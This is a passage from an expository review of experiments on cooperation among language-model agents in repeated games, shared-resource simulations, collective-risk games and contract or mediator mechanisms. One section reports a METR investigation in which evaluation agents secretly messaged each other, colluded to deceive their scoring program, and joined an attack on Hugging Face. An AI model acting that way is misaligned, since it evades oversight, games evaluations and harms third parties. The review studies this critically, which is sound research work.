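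### Testing the explanation

A longer history changes both the length and the content of the prompt. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates with those for real histories.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
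|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

This is the best evidence that the content of the history matters, because the prompt stayed the same length. But all five models also cooperated more with the invented record than with a real two-round history. The invented rounds therefore both removed the bad history and gave the models a long record of successful cooperation to continue, which could hide any harm from length itself. Filling the 78 rounds with neutral text would test for that harm more directly.

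A similar test in the traveler's dilemma mixed invented defections with invented cooperation. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative record but 3.1% after the mixed one. Gemma 3 12B's cooperation rate fell much less, from 99.0% to 94.5%.

Another test paired a copy that saw two rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy with the shorter history cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. However, Player 1 always had the short history and Player 2 the long one. The game gives its two players different payoffs, so their roles may account for some of the gap.

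The public goods game avoids this problem because all players have the same payoffs. Among three GPT-OSS-20B copies, the one that saw two rounds of history cooperated 37.7% of the time, while the two that saw 80 rounds cooperated 5.0% of the time. Since all three played in the same group, the difference in visible history is the likely cause. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 5 for Gemma 3 12B and about zero for both Llama models.

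Liu and colleagues also conclude that copies with long histories spread distrust through the group, but Llama 4 Scout's results contradict this. Its groups of three cooperated 82.6% of the time when every copy saw two rounds of history, 88.7% when one copy saw 80 rounds, and 90.1% when two copies did. Cooperation fell only when all three saw 80 rounds, to an average of 45.8%, and results in that condition varied widely between runs.

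Word counts give weaker evidence about the cause. The researchers counted words they classed as cooperative, such as "trust" and "mutual", or defensive, such as "risk" and "betray", in the models' written reasoning. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand, while its defensive words fell only slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. The researchers conclude that the models lose the intention to cooperate rather than become more suspicious.

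But a model that has decided to defect will naturally write less about cooperation, so the counts can't show which came first. They also don't account for context, so the "mutual" in "mutual defection" is counted as a cooperative word. In one late round, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was little more than a copy of the previous round's results, which suggests it had stopped analysing the game. Fine-tuning one model on far-sighted reasoning tests the causal claim more directly, and it raised cooperation.

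Finally, the researchers told the models to choose without explaining. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B then cooperated every time in the trust game, compared with 6.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing. Reasoning lowered that model's cooperation more in this game than in any other tested. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation fell by more than 10 percentage points in 16 of the 18 affected combinations with written reasoning and in 11 without it. Written reasoning therefore often makes the decline worse, but the decline can occur without it.

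GPT-OSS-20B, for example, still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% in the prisoner's dilemma. But the GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before they answer, so telling them not to explain may not have stopped them from reasoning.

A steady cooperation rate without written reasoning can also mean that a model is not responding to the game. When Gemma 3 12B answered directly, it contributed nothing in the public goods game at eight of the nine history lengths. With written reasoning and 80 visible rounds, it contributed 53% of the time.

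### Comparisons with people and other models

Liu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), reported in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, in which 368 university students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Partners changed at random after every round and stayed anonymous. Before each choice, students saw what they and their current partner had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings.

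With no history, cooperation fell to about 10%. It peaked at about 60% with two visible rounds and was significantly lower with four. Ma and colleagues explain this with a formula for the probability that a conditional cooperator cooperates with another player of the same type, who has cooperated in n of the last L visible rounds:

(n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.3^L)

The first factor reflects the extra weight of past defections, which grows as the record gets longer. The second reflects the greater stability of a longer record of cooperation. If the partner cooperated in half the visible rounds, the probability of cooperation falls from about 80% with two rounds to 76% with four. If the partner always cooperated, it rises from 91% to 99%. A longer history therefore makes cooperation more likely when the partner's record is good and less likely when it is mixed, much as the invented histories did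 for the language models.

The human experiment stopped at four rounds, so it can't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that people with an excessively long memory become overwhelmed by historical noise.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, cooperated less when it had a longer history. One hundred agents moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. When the agents had assigned personalities, cooperation fell from 90% with no history to 26% with one past interaction per neighbour and 8% with three. Without personalities, it fell only from 96% to 51%. Even with no history, the agents could see each neighbour's current action, which may explain why they cooperated so much more than the models with no history in *The Memory Curse*.

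This setting also made defections hard to avoid. On average, half the agents started as defectors, and the program reversed 3% of all choices at random. Agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism probably added more defections, which would help explain why personalities made the decline so much steeper.

Shortening the history partway through a game may not restore cooperation. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed a partner's past defections from the prompt after 14 of 20 rounds. Cooperation then fell by 5.1 percentage points, about the same as the 5.4-point fall when the record was left unchanged. But the partner was a program that always defected, so new defections soon replaced the deleted ones, and defecting remained the right response.

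A longer history doesn't always reduce cooperation, either. Fontana and colleagues found that it made Llama 2 more cooperative with an opponent that always defected. The effect also depends on training. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues found that increasing the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered average cooperation in every version trained beyond the base model.

*The Memory Curse* tested only open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, so its rates may not apply to the strongest current models. It ran each setting only three times, so its averages at long history lengths are often imprecise. The models also played only copies of themselves, so a tendency to retaliate affected both sides. Retaliation would protect a model from exploitation by a partner that keeps defecting, but the paper did not measure whether a longer history improves that protection.

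## Groups that share a resource, a risk or a task

In the public goods games described so far, players start every round with new points, however badly the last round went. But in a fishing ground, a large catch today leaves fewer fish for tomorrow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation for testing whether groups of language models can preserve such a resource. The models tested in the paper are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the simulation.

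### A lake that can run out

Five copies of one model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every copy privately decides how much to catch. The copies then see what each caught and can discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts up to 12 months. Two other stories, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

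Suppose each copy catches 10 tons in the first month. The remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the group can repeat this every month, and each copy ends the year with 120 tons. If each catches 12 tons instead, the remaining 40 become 80. A second month at that rate leaves 20, which become 40. The group catches all of these in the third month, and each copy ends with 32 tons.

A copy can still gain by overfishing slightly. If one copy takes 11 tons while the others take 10, the next month starts with 98 tons. The group must then catch 48 tons instead of 50 to bring the stock back to 100, so each copy catches 0.4 tons less if they share the cut equally. The copy that overfished gains 0.6 tons overall, while the group loses 1. Leaving a ton in the lake is therefore like contributing a point to a five-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2.

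Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three stories.

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months survived | Average harvest per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

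Most of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month. Each copy got about 20 tons of fish, as much as it would have caught in two months of careful fishing. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this well, because the copies harmed themselves too. Piatti and colleagues suspect that the models did not think through the long-term effects of their choices.

In separate tests where models decided alone, even the best chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. Models that did so more often also kept the resource going for longer (R² = 0.92). But more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that this skill made the resource last longer.

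When the researchers removed discussion for the four models that had survived most often, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the copies had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. The rules didn't enforce these agreements, but all the copies could see which ones broke them.

These agreements were fragile. In another test, a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o copies after three months. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer. In at least one run, the original copies persuaded the newcomer to take less.

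### "What if everybody did that?"

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They told each copy, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this sentence, groups survived an average of four months longer, and each copy harvested 29 more units.

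However, this sentence also gives the model the sustainable limit, which it would otherwise have to calculate. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of coordination between agents, leaves the sentence out of GovSim for a similar reason. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that most of the improvement came from the number, not the moral principle, and that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. The original result is therefore stronger evidence that models will respect a limit they know than that moral reasoning makes them cooperate.

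### Why reasoning helps with the lake

Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models. They also tested models trained for reasoning, which did better than general-purpose models of similar size but needed more computation. Silverio and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 could sustain the resource, contrary to the original conclusion that only the largest models could.

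A third replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), covered only the fishing story, with three runs per setting. It found that large models could sustain the fish with or without the universalization sentence, while smaller models failed without it. The study also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and reported that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave more like the strong ones.

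Reasoning helps here, but reasoning models free-ride in public goods games. This is probably because defecting in a one-shot game doesn't hurt the player later, whereas overusing the lake does so within a month or two. A player who takes an equal share of all the fish at once gets 20 tons and gives up another 100.

Repetition alone doesn't have this effect. The model o1-mini free-rode in the 15-round game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where it could never run out of tokens the way the lake can run out of fish.

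Foresight explains why a selfish model wouldn't empty the lake, but not why it would stop at 10 tons when taking 11 would benefit it slightly more. Discussion and the public record of catches may help explain that restraint. Reasoning models may also be better at the arithmetic, which would fit the finding that weaker models improve when the prompt gives them the number. Van Erven and colleagues compared different models, so other differences in training may also contribute.

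*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in which agents playing repeated games preserved a shared resource better when the researchers had them explicitly consider future consequences.

### A risk that everyone shares

In the collective-risk dilemma, a group must raise enough money to prevent a possible disaster. Researchers designed the game to study collective decisions about climate change. In the version used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, the disaster happens with a known probability p, and everyone loses what they have left.

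An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes that share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40(1 − p). At a risk of 10%, that is 36, so the group does better on average by contributing nothing. At 90%, it is 4, so the group should reach the target exactly. The two options have the same expected payoff at 50%.

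When the risk is above 50%, the game is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. If the other five players pay exactly their shares, a player who pays nothing makes the group fail and, at 90% risk, can expect to keep 4 units instead of 20. But if nobody else pays, contributing would only waste a player's money.

The researchers tested five models in groups of six copies at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100%, with ten games at each level. The basic prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but stated no goal for the individual player. Another version used neutral wording and said that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows how many of their 40 units players contributed on average.

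| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Basic prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
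| Best for the group | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the basic prompt, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. People respond much more to risk. Huynh and colleagues note that half of the human groups playing by the same rules raised enough money at 90% risk, but none did at 10%.

Four models contributed even when there was no risk, though this helped nobody. Caution can't explain those contributions, although a very cautious player might reasonably give up 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything. Neutral wording alone hardly changed the zero-risk contributions. Stating the selfish goal brought them close to nothing for Claude and Gemini and cut Qwen's sharply. Without a stated goal, these models seem to default to contributing an equal share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, once it had the goal, clearly contributed less at low risk than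 at high risk.

Misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't fully explain the pattern either. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher expected payoff at each level of risk, yet they contributed about the same amount regardless of the risk. GPT-4 could likewise give the right answer in the battle of the sexes without acting on it.

### One missed payment

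Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who do this raise 108 units and miss the target. At 90% risk, each can expect to keep only 2.2 units, less than the 4 they could expect if nobody had contributed. If each had contributed 2 more units, the group would have met the target and each player would have kept 20. Qwen skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have based its choice on the round number rather than on how much the group had raised. Bin Tareaf had found a similar last-round mistake in a smaller Qwen model.

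This habit also hurt other models. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If five players pay 20 units and one pays 18, the group raises 118, two short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku could make up for the missing payment because they usually paid slightly more than necessary. An exact equal split costs the least if everyone pays their share, but the group misses the target if anyone pays less.

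The models did respond to their partners, though not in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five programs that followed fixed rules, for a total of 1,000 games. The model played perfectly in only 186 of them, and in all 186 the best strategy was to contribute an equal share. When all five partners contributed the maximum, Grok 4.20 contributed an average of 16 units after the target was safe. The prompt did not show the running total, so Grok may have added it up wrongly. In mixed groups, most of the other models took advantage of Grok's high contributions by contributing less when more of their partners were copies of it.

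Within a group, the player who contributes less earns more, because everyone faces the same pool and the same risk. Choosing models by their earnings can therefore harm the group. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen came to dominate. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. A model's success can depend on whether users compare it with its own teammates or with agents in other groups.

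### Paying to help a colleague

Agents that work together can face a similar conflict. An agent that checks a claim or looks for a danger uses its own time and computing budget, while the benefit may go to another agent. Economists call this moral hazard when the effort is hard to observe and whoever makes it gets only part of the benefit.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this problem into a game for two agents. Each agent must choose from several options, one of which is unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one and then post a warning. To check, the partner gives up a task worth 0.35 points and incurs a fee. An agent earns 0.15 points for choosing correctly and another 0.50 if both do. Without a warning, an agent is likely to choose the unsafe option, because it looks the most valuable.

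With a fee of 0.20, each agent earns 0.45 points (0.15 + 0.50 − 0.20) if both help. If neither helps and both choose wrongly, each earns 0.35. An agent that receives help without giving any earns 0.50, while its partner loses 0.20. Any fee between 0.15 and 0.30 makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the danger 98.9% of the time when the fee was 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Helping stops benefiting the individual at 0.15, but the model mostly stopped only around the fee at which helping no longer benefited the pair.

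In a second experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the model's share of the team's reward. Helping always benefited the pair, but it benefited the model only if its share was large enough, which meant more than 45% when the fee was 0.10. Sol now followed its own interest closely. It never helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05 points, and always helped when helping would raise its payoff by the same amount.

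Claude Fable 5 showed almost the opposite pattern, so either experiment alone would have given a misleading picture of both models. In the second experiment, it helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping lowered its own payoff. In the first, it helped only 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Both models answered every question about the second experiment's payoffs correctly, so neither misread that game. In its written reasoning, Fable sometimes acknowledged that helping would lower its payoff and put the other agent's safety first.

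Team success can also be a misleading measure of cooperation. Malenfant let the models revise their own instructions based on their scores. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it looked up the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had learned that the option that looked most valuable was the unsafe one, so the agents no longer needed each other's help. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5% with one change and 0% with another.

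### Agents that gave up their own task

Outside designed games, agents have also made sacrifices for a group. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to deceive the program that would score them, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

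Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, and only the other agents could use the results. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers who had little budget left. One agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run was a poor trade. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent cancelled its experiment because it decided the risk to its own task was too great.

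An agent whose run is about to end can't be repaid later, so these cases resemble cooperation in the last round of a game. But many volunteers gave up little, because they had almost finished or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. METR's cases show that agents sometimes make such sacrifices, but not how often they would if they had more to lose.

The reasons are also uncertain. *AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports three possible explanations from the sociologist Or Rubin. The agents may have given in to pressure because developers train them to be agreeable, they may have imitated human stories of solidarity, or their training may have rewarded group success. Whatever the cause, the agents' cooperation served their group at the expense of OpenAI's test and of Hugging Face, so a disposition to help other agents is not always good for people.

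### Do games predict teamwork?

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether short games can predict how well agents work together, which would give companies a cheap way to screen models. Each of 41 open models played six games, including a public goods game, a collective-risk game and two versions of a game with a shared resource. Copies of the same model then worked in four teams that used a shared budget to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. Another model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

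The researchers conclude that behaviour in the games robustly predicts results at work, even after they account for model size and standard test scores. Their detailed results are much less consistent. In the table, a plus sign means that models with more of the behaviour produced better reports, after adjusting for the other measures.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
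|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to the group in the public goods game | − | + | − |
| Contributing in the collective-risk game | + | + | − |
| Making more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | + | − | − |
| Taking more from a shared resource | − | + | no clear effect |
| Taking more when players can punish each other | + | − | + |
| Withdrawing more from a pool to improve one's own work | − | − | − |

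Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Taking more was associated with much higher report quality in one of the two shared-resource games and much lower quality in the other, although the games are nearly identical. Such a reversal often means that two measures are too closely related for a statistical model to separate their effects.

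Only the last behaviour in the table shows the same direction for all three outcomes, but it is not a clear measure of selfishness. In that game, a player pays for each unit withdrawn, and the units improve the group's work. If all ten players withdraw 5 units, both groups fail and each player loses 5. If all withdraw 6, both groups succeed and each player gains 14. Withdrawing more, up to 6 units each, therefore contributes to the team.

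The 17,388 simulated projects are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a model's game scores are the same in all its projects. The comparison therefore rests on 41 models, many from the same families. Kumar and colleagues' formula has no separate term for other differences between models, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

In the study, prompting models to think about what others know and want made them slightly more cooperative in the games. Similar prompts in the science projects made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. The projects may also test something different from the games, since the agents share a goal and have no separate payoff to protect. A model's results in them could reflect how competent and organized it is rather than how selfish or generous it is.

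A general cooperation score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave at work. Games are likely to be more useful when they copy the incentives of a particular job. A company that wants to know whether its agents will check each other's work could run a test in which agents have to give something up to check, then vary how much they give up, the instructions and the partners.

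## Rules and agreements that make cooperation pay

A self-interested player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because the rules reward defection. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents can't choose the agents' goals, but can often change the rules they interact under. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test whether language models recognize when such a change makes cooperation the better choice. The newer models almost always defected in one-shot games when told to maximize their own points. The researchers kept that instruction and added one of four mechanisms to the same games.

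### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is the repetition described earlier, in which the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again and can see the last three rounds.

Under a reputation rule, players get a new random partner every round and see what that partner did in recent rounds with others, much as buyers check a seller's ratings. A fuller record also shows how those other players had behaved earlier. This can matter because some defections are punishments. If A defects against B because B exploited C, both records show A's defection, but only the fuller one shows what B did to C.

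A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It announces in advance what it will do for each possible number of delegating players. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the delegating player if only one does. The table gives the player's own payoff.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
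|---|---|---|---|
| Player delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than the other two actions, and it earns more when the partner also delegates. This depends on the mediator's condition for cooperating. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, a player who delegated alone would get 0 points against a defector.

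A contract attaches payments to actions and takes effect only if every player signs it. Suppose a player who defects must pay a cooperating partner 2 points. Each cell gives the player's payoff and then the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is now the dominant action. The contract only transfers points from one player to the other. Any payment above 1 point would have the same effect, because without the contract, defecting gains a player 1 point whatever the partner does.

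### Cooperation is an equilibrium, but not the only one

Suppose every player in a game prefers a particular outcome to one of the game's Nash equilibria, as they might prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms allows players to obtain the payoffs of the preferred outcome in equilibrium. Under repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round.

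The theorem uses subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone at any point, even after someone has broken the pattern. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. The proof for reputation requires the fuller record. With the simple record, or with records that stop after a fixed number of rounds as in the experiments, the researchers prove only the weaker result that cooperation can be an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

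The theorem doesn't show that players will reach the cooperative equilibrium. Under all four mechanisms, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and refuse to sign any contract. For example, a player can't bring a contract into force alone if the partner won't sign.

A good contract does make it safer to try to leave that equilibrium. A player who signs the contract above loses nothing if the partner refuses, and if the partner also signs, both players' payoffs rise from 1 to 2. But in a repeated game, a player who cooperates first with a partner who always defects loses a point.

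### What the six models did

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma, and the trust game. The researchers tested every combination of models, including copies of the same one, for every mechanism except reputation, where partners changed at random. They ran each combination three times, and the study produced more than 50,000 decisions.

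The models also had to design the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one, and then all players voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract version, whether to sign the winning contract.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the published averages converted to this scale.

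| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
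| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts did best overall, but repetition did best in the trust game and may be as good as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also tested repetition in the prisoner's dilemma with four other settings, changing the chance of another round or the number of visible rounds, and the score stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

The advantage of contracts comes mostly from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back, so a contract that charges free-riders more than half a point makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do. When the game is repeated, punishing a free-rider also hurts the other contributors.

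Contracts also carry a risk that the other mechanisms don't, because the payments can exceed anything at stake in the game. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player keeps when nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points from full cooperation. These averages varied widely between repetitions, but they show that a high group total can hide large transfers between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

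The ranking may also depend on how the researchers set up each mechanism. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that the study compares particular implementations, and that the voting procedure may explain some of the success of mediation and contracts.

### Whether the models understood the new rules

The proposals are good evidence of understanding, because a model has to work out which rules would change a self-interested player's choice. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and sometimes better. The figure was 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different payoffs. Claude's contracts succeeded in 83% of cases there, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

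A group needs only one good proposal, so weaker models can benefit from a stronger model's. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates.

GPT-4o and Qwen delegated less reliably to the winning mediator. As in the one-shot games, GPT-4o sometimes recognized the dominant action, which was now to delegate, but then chose at random. It scored 0.24 under mediation, compared with 0.76 or more for Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini. GPT-4o therefore failed partly because it didn't act on a correct analysis, much as GPT-4 failed to use its own predictions.

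The researchers had GPT-5.2 label the models' written reasoning with any of 15 types of justification. The most common were maximizing one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. Fairness, social norms and beating the other player almost never appeared.

The prompt told the models to maximize their points, so the frequency of self-interested reasons is weak evidence on its own. The change in reasons under different rules is stronger evidence. Under repetition and reputation, models often wrote about trust or influencing a partner, but they rarely did under mediation and contracts, where no later round follows. Their choices changed too, and the newer models went from near-universal defection to frequent cooperation even though their goal was still selfish.

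So these models can often find cooperation when it serves them. Their cooperation here doesn't require any concern for the other player.

### Selection for higher payoffs

Users may switch to whichever model earns the most. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that earn more become more common. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps. At each step, the program calculated how much each model would earn against the current population and increased the shares of the higher earners. With the researchers' settings, if one model earned 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grew by about 10.5% per step.

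Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the population, so the share of GPT-4o, which still cooperated fairly often, shrank. The other models then had no cooperators left to exploit. In three of the four games, the population's final average payoff was exactly the payoff from universal defection.

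With a mechanism, selection raised the score instead, from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 under mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 under contracts. The contract in the worked example shows why, since a model that defects under it loses a point. Under repetition, models that cooperate with each other and stop cooperating with defectors can earn 2 points a round together, while persistent defectors soon get only 1. Reliable models also meet better partners as unreliable ones become rarer.

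A model's early success could depend on others' mistakes. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started as the second-highest earner and finished as the second-lowest.

The simulation changes how common each of the six models is but keeps their play fixed, so it can't show what would happen if developers trained a new model to exploit the mechanism. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so a population that started with more defectors might not reach cooperation. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation because partners changed every round in that setting.

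### Why reputation helped so little

A record of a player's past moves gives that player a reason to cooperate only if later partners reward cooperation. But the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except Gemini free-rode or undercut its partners at least half the time. Later partners could see a record of each defection. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners keep changing, a few uncooperative players may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions.

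The models also seemed to have trouble interpreting the records. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the changed incentives outright, while a player has to work out what a history implies. That would explain why the fuller record led to less cooperation than the simple one, even though in theory the extra detail should help.

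The researchers also report that reputation worked better when the models saw fewer rounds, which resembles the memory curse, but the evidence is weak. With the fuller record, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.89 points in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two rounds, 1.09 when it saw three and 1.80 when it saw four, so chance probably played a large part.

Reputation did raise payoffs in the stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. With the simple record, the average payoff rose from 3.67 to 4.96 points out of 5. This suggests that models can use a record to judge whether a partner is safe to cooperate with, but often fail to protect their own record when defecting is tempting.

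Public gossip, a different form of reputation, has had more success. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one agent can give up c points so that another gains b, and no two agents meet twice. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to severe criticism. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gossip can sustain cooperation when the weight agents give to the next round is at least c/b. If the donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 2, that threshold is 1/2. Universal defection remains an equilibrium here too.

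Gossip consistently raised cooperation in experiments with eight models. Reasoning models cooperated only when a good reputation would benefit them later, while some chat models cooperated even when it didn't benefit them. Good-or-bad labels could not fully replace gossip messages, plausibly because messages also let the agents agree on what counts as good behaviour. The records in CoopEval did not let models do this.

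Information about a partner can also produce cooperation for poor reasons. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them, which resembles telling a model that it faces a copy. Cooperation generally rose with the score, though much more in some models than in others. But Tewolde reports that arbitrary scores had nearly the same effect as scores based on a meaningful comparison. Some models cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable.

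### Agreements without enforcement

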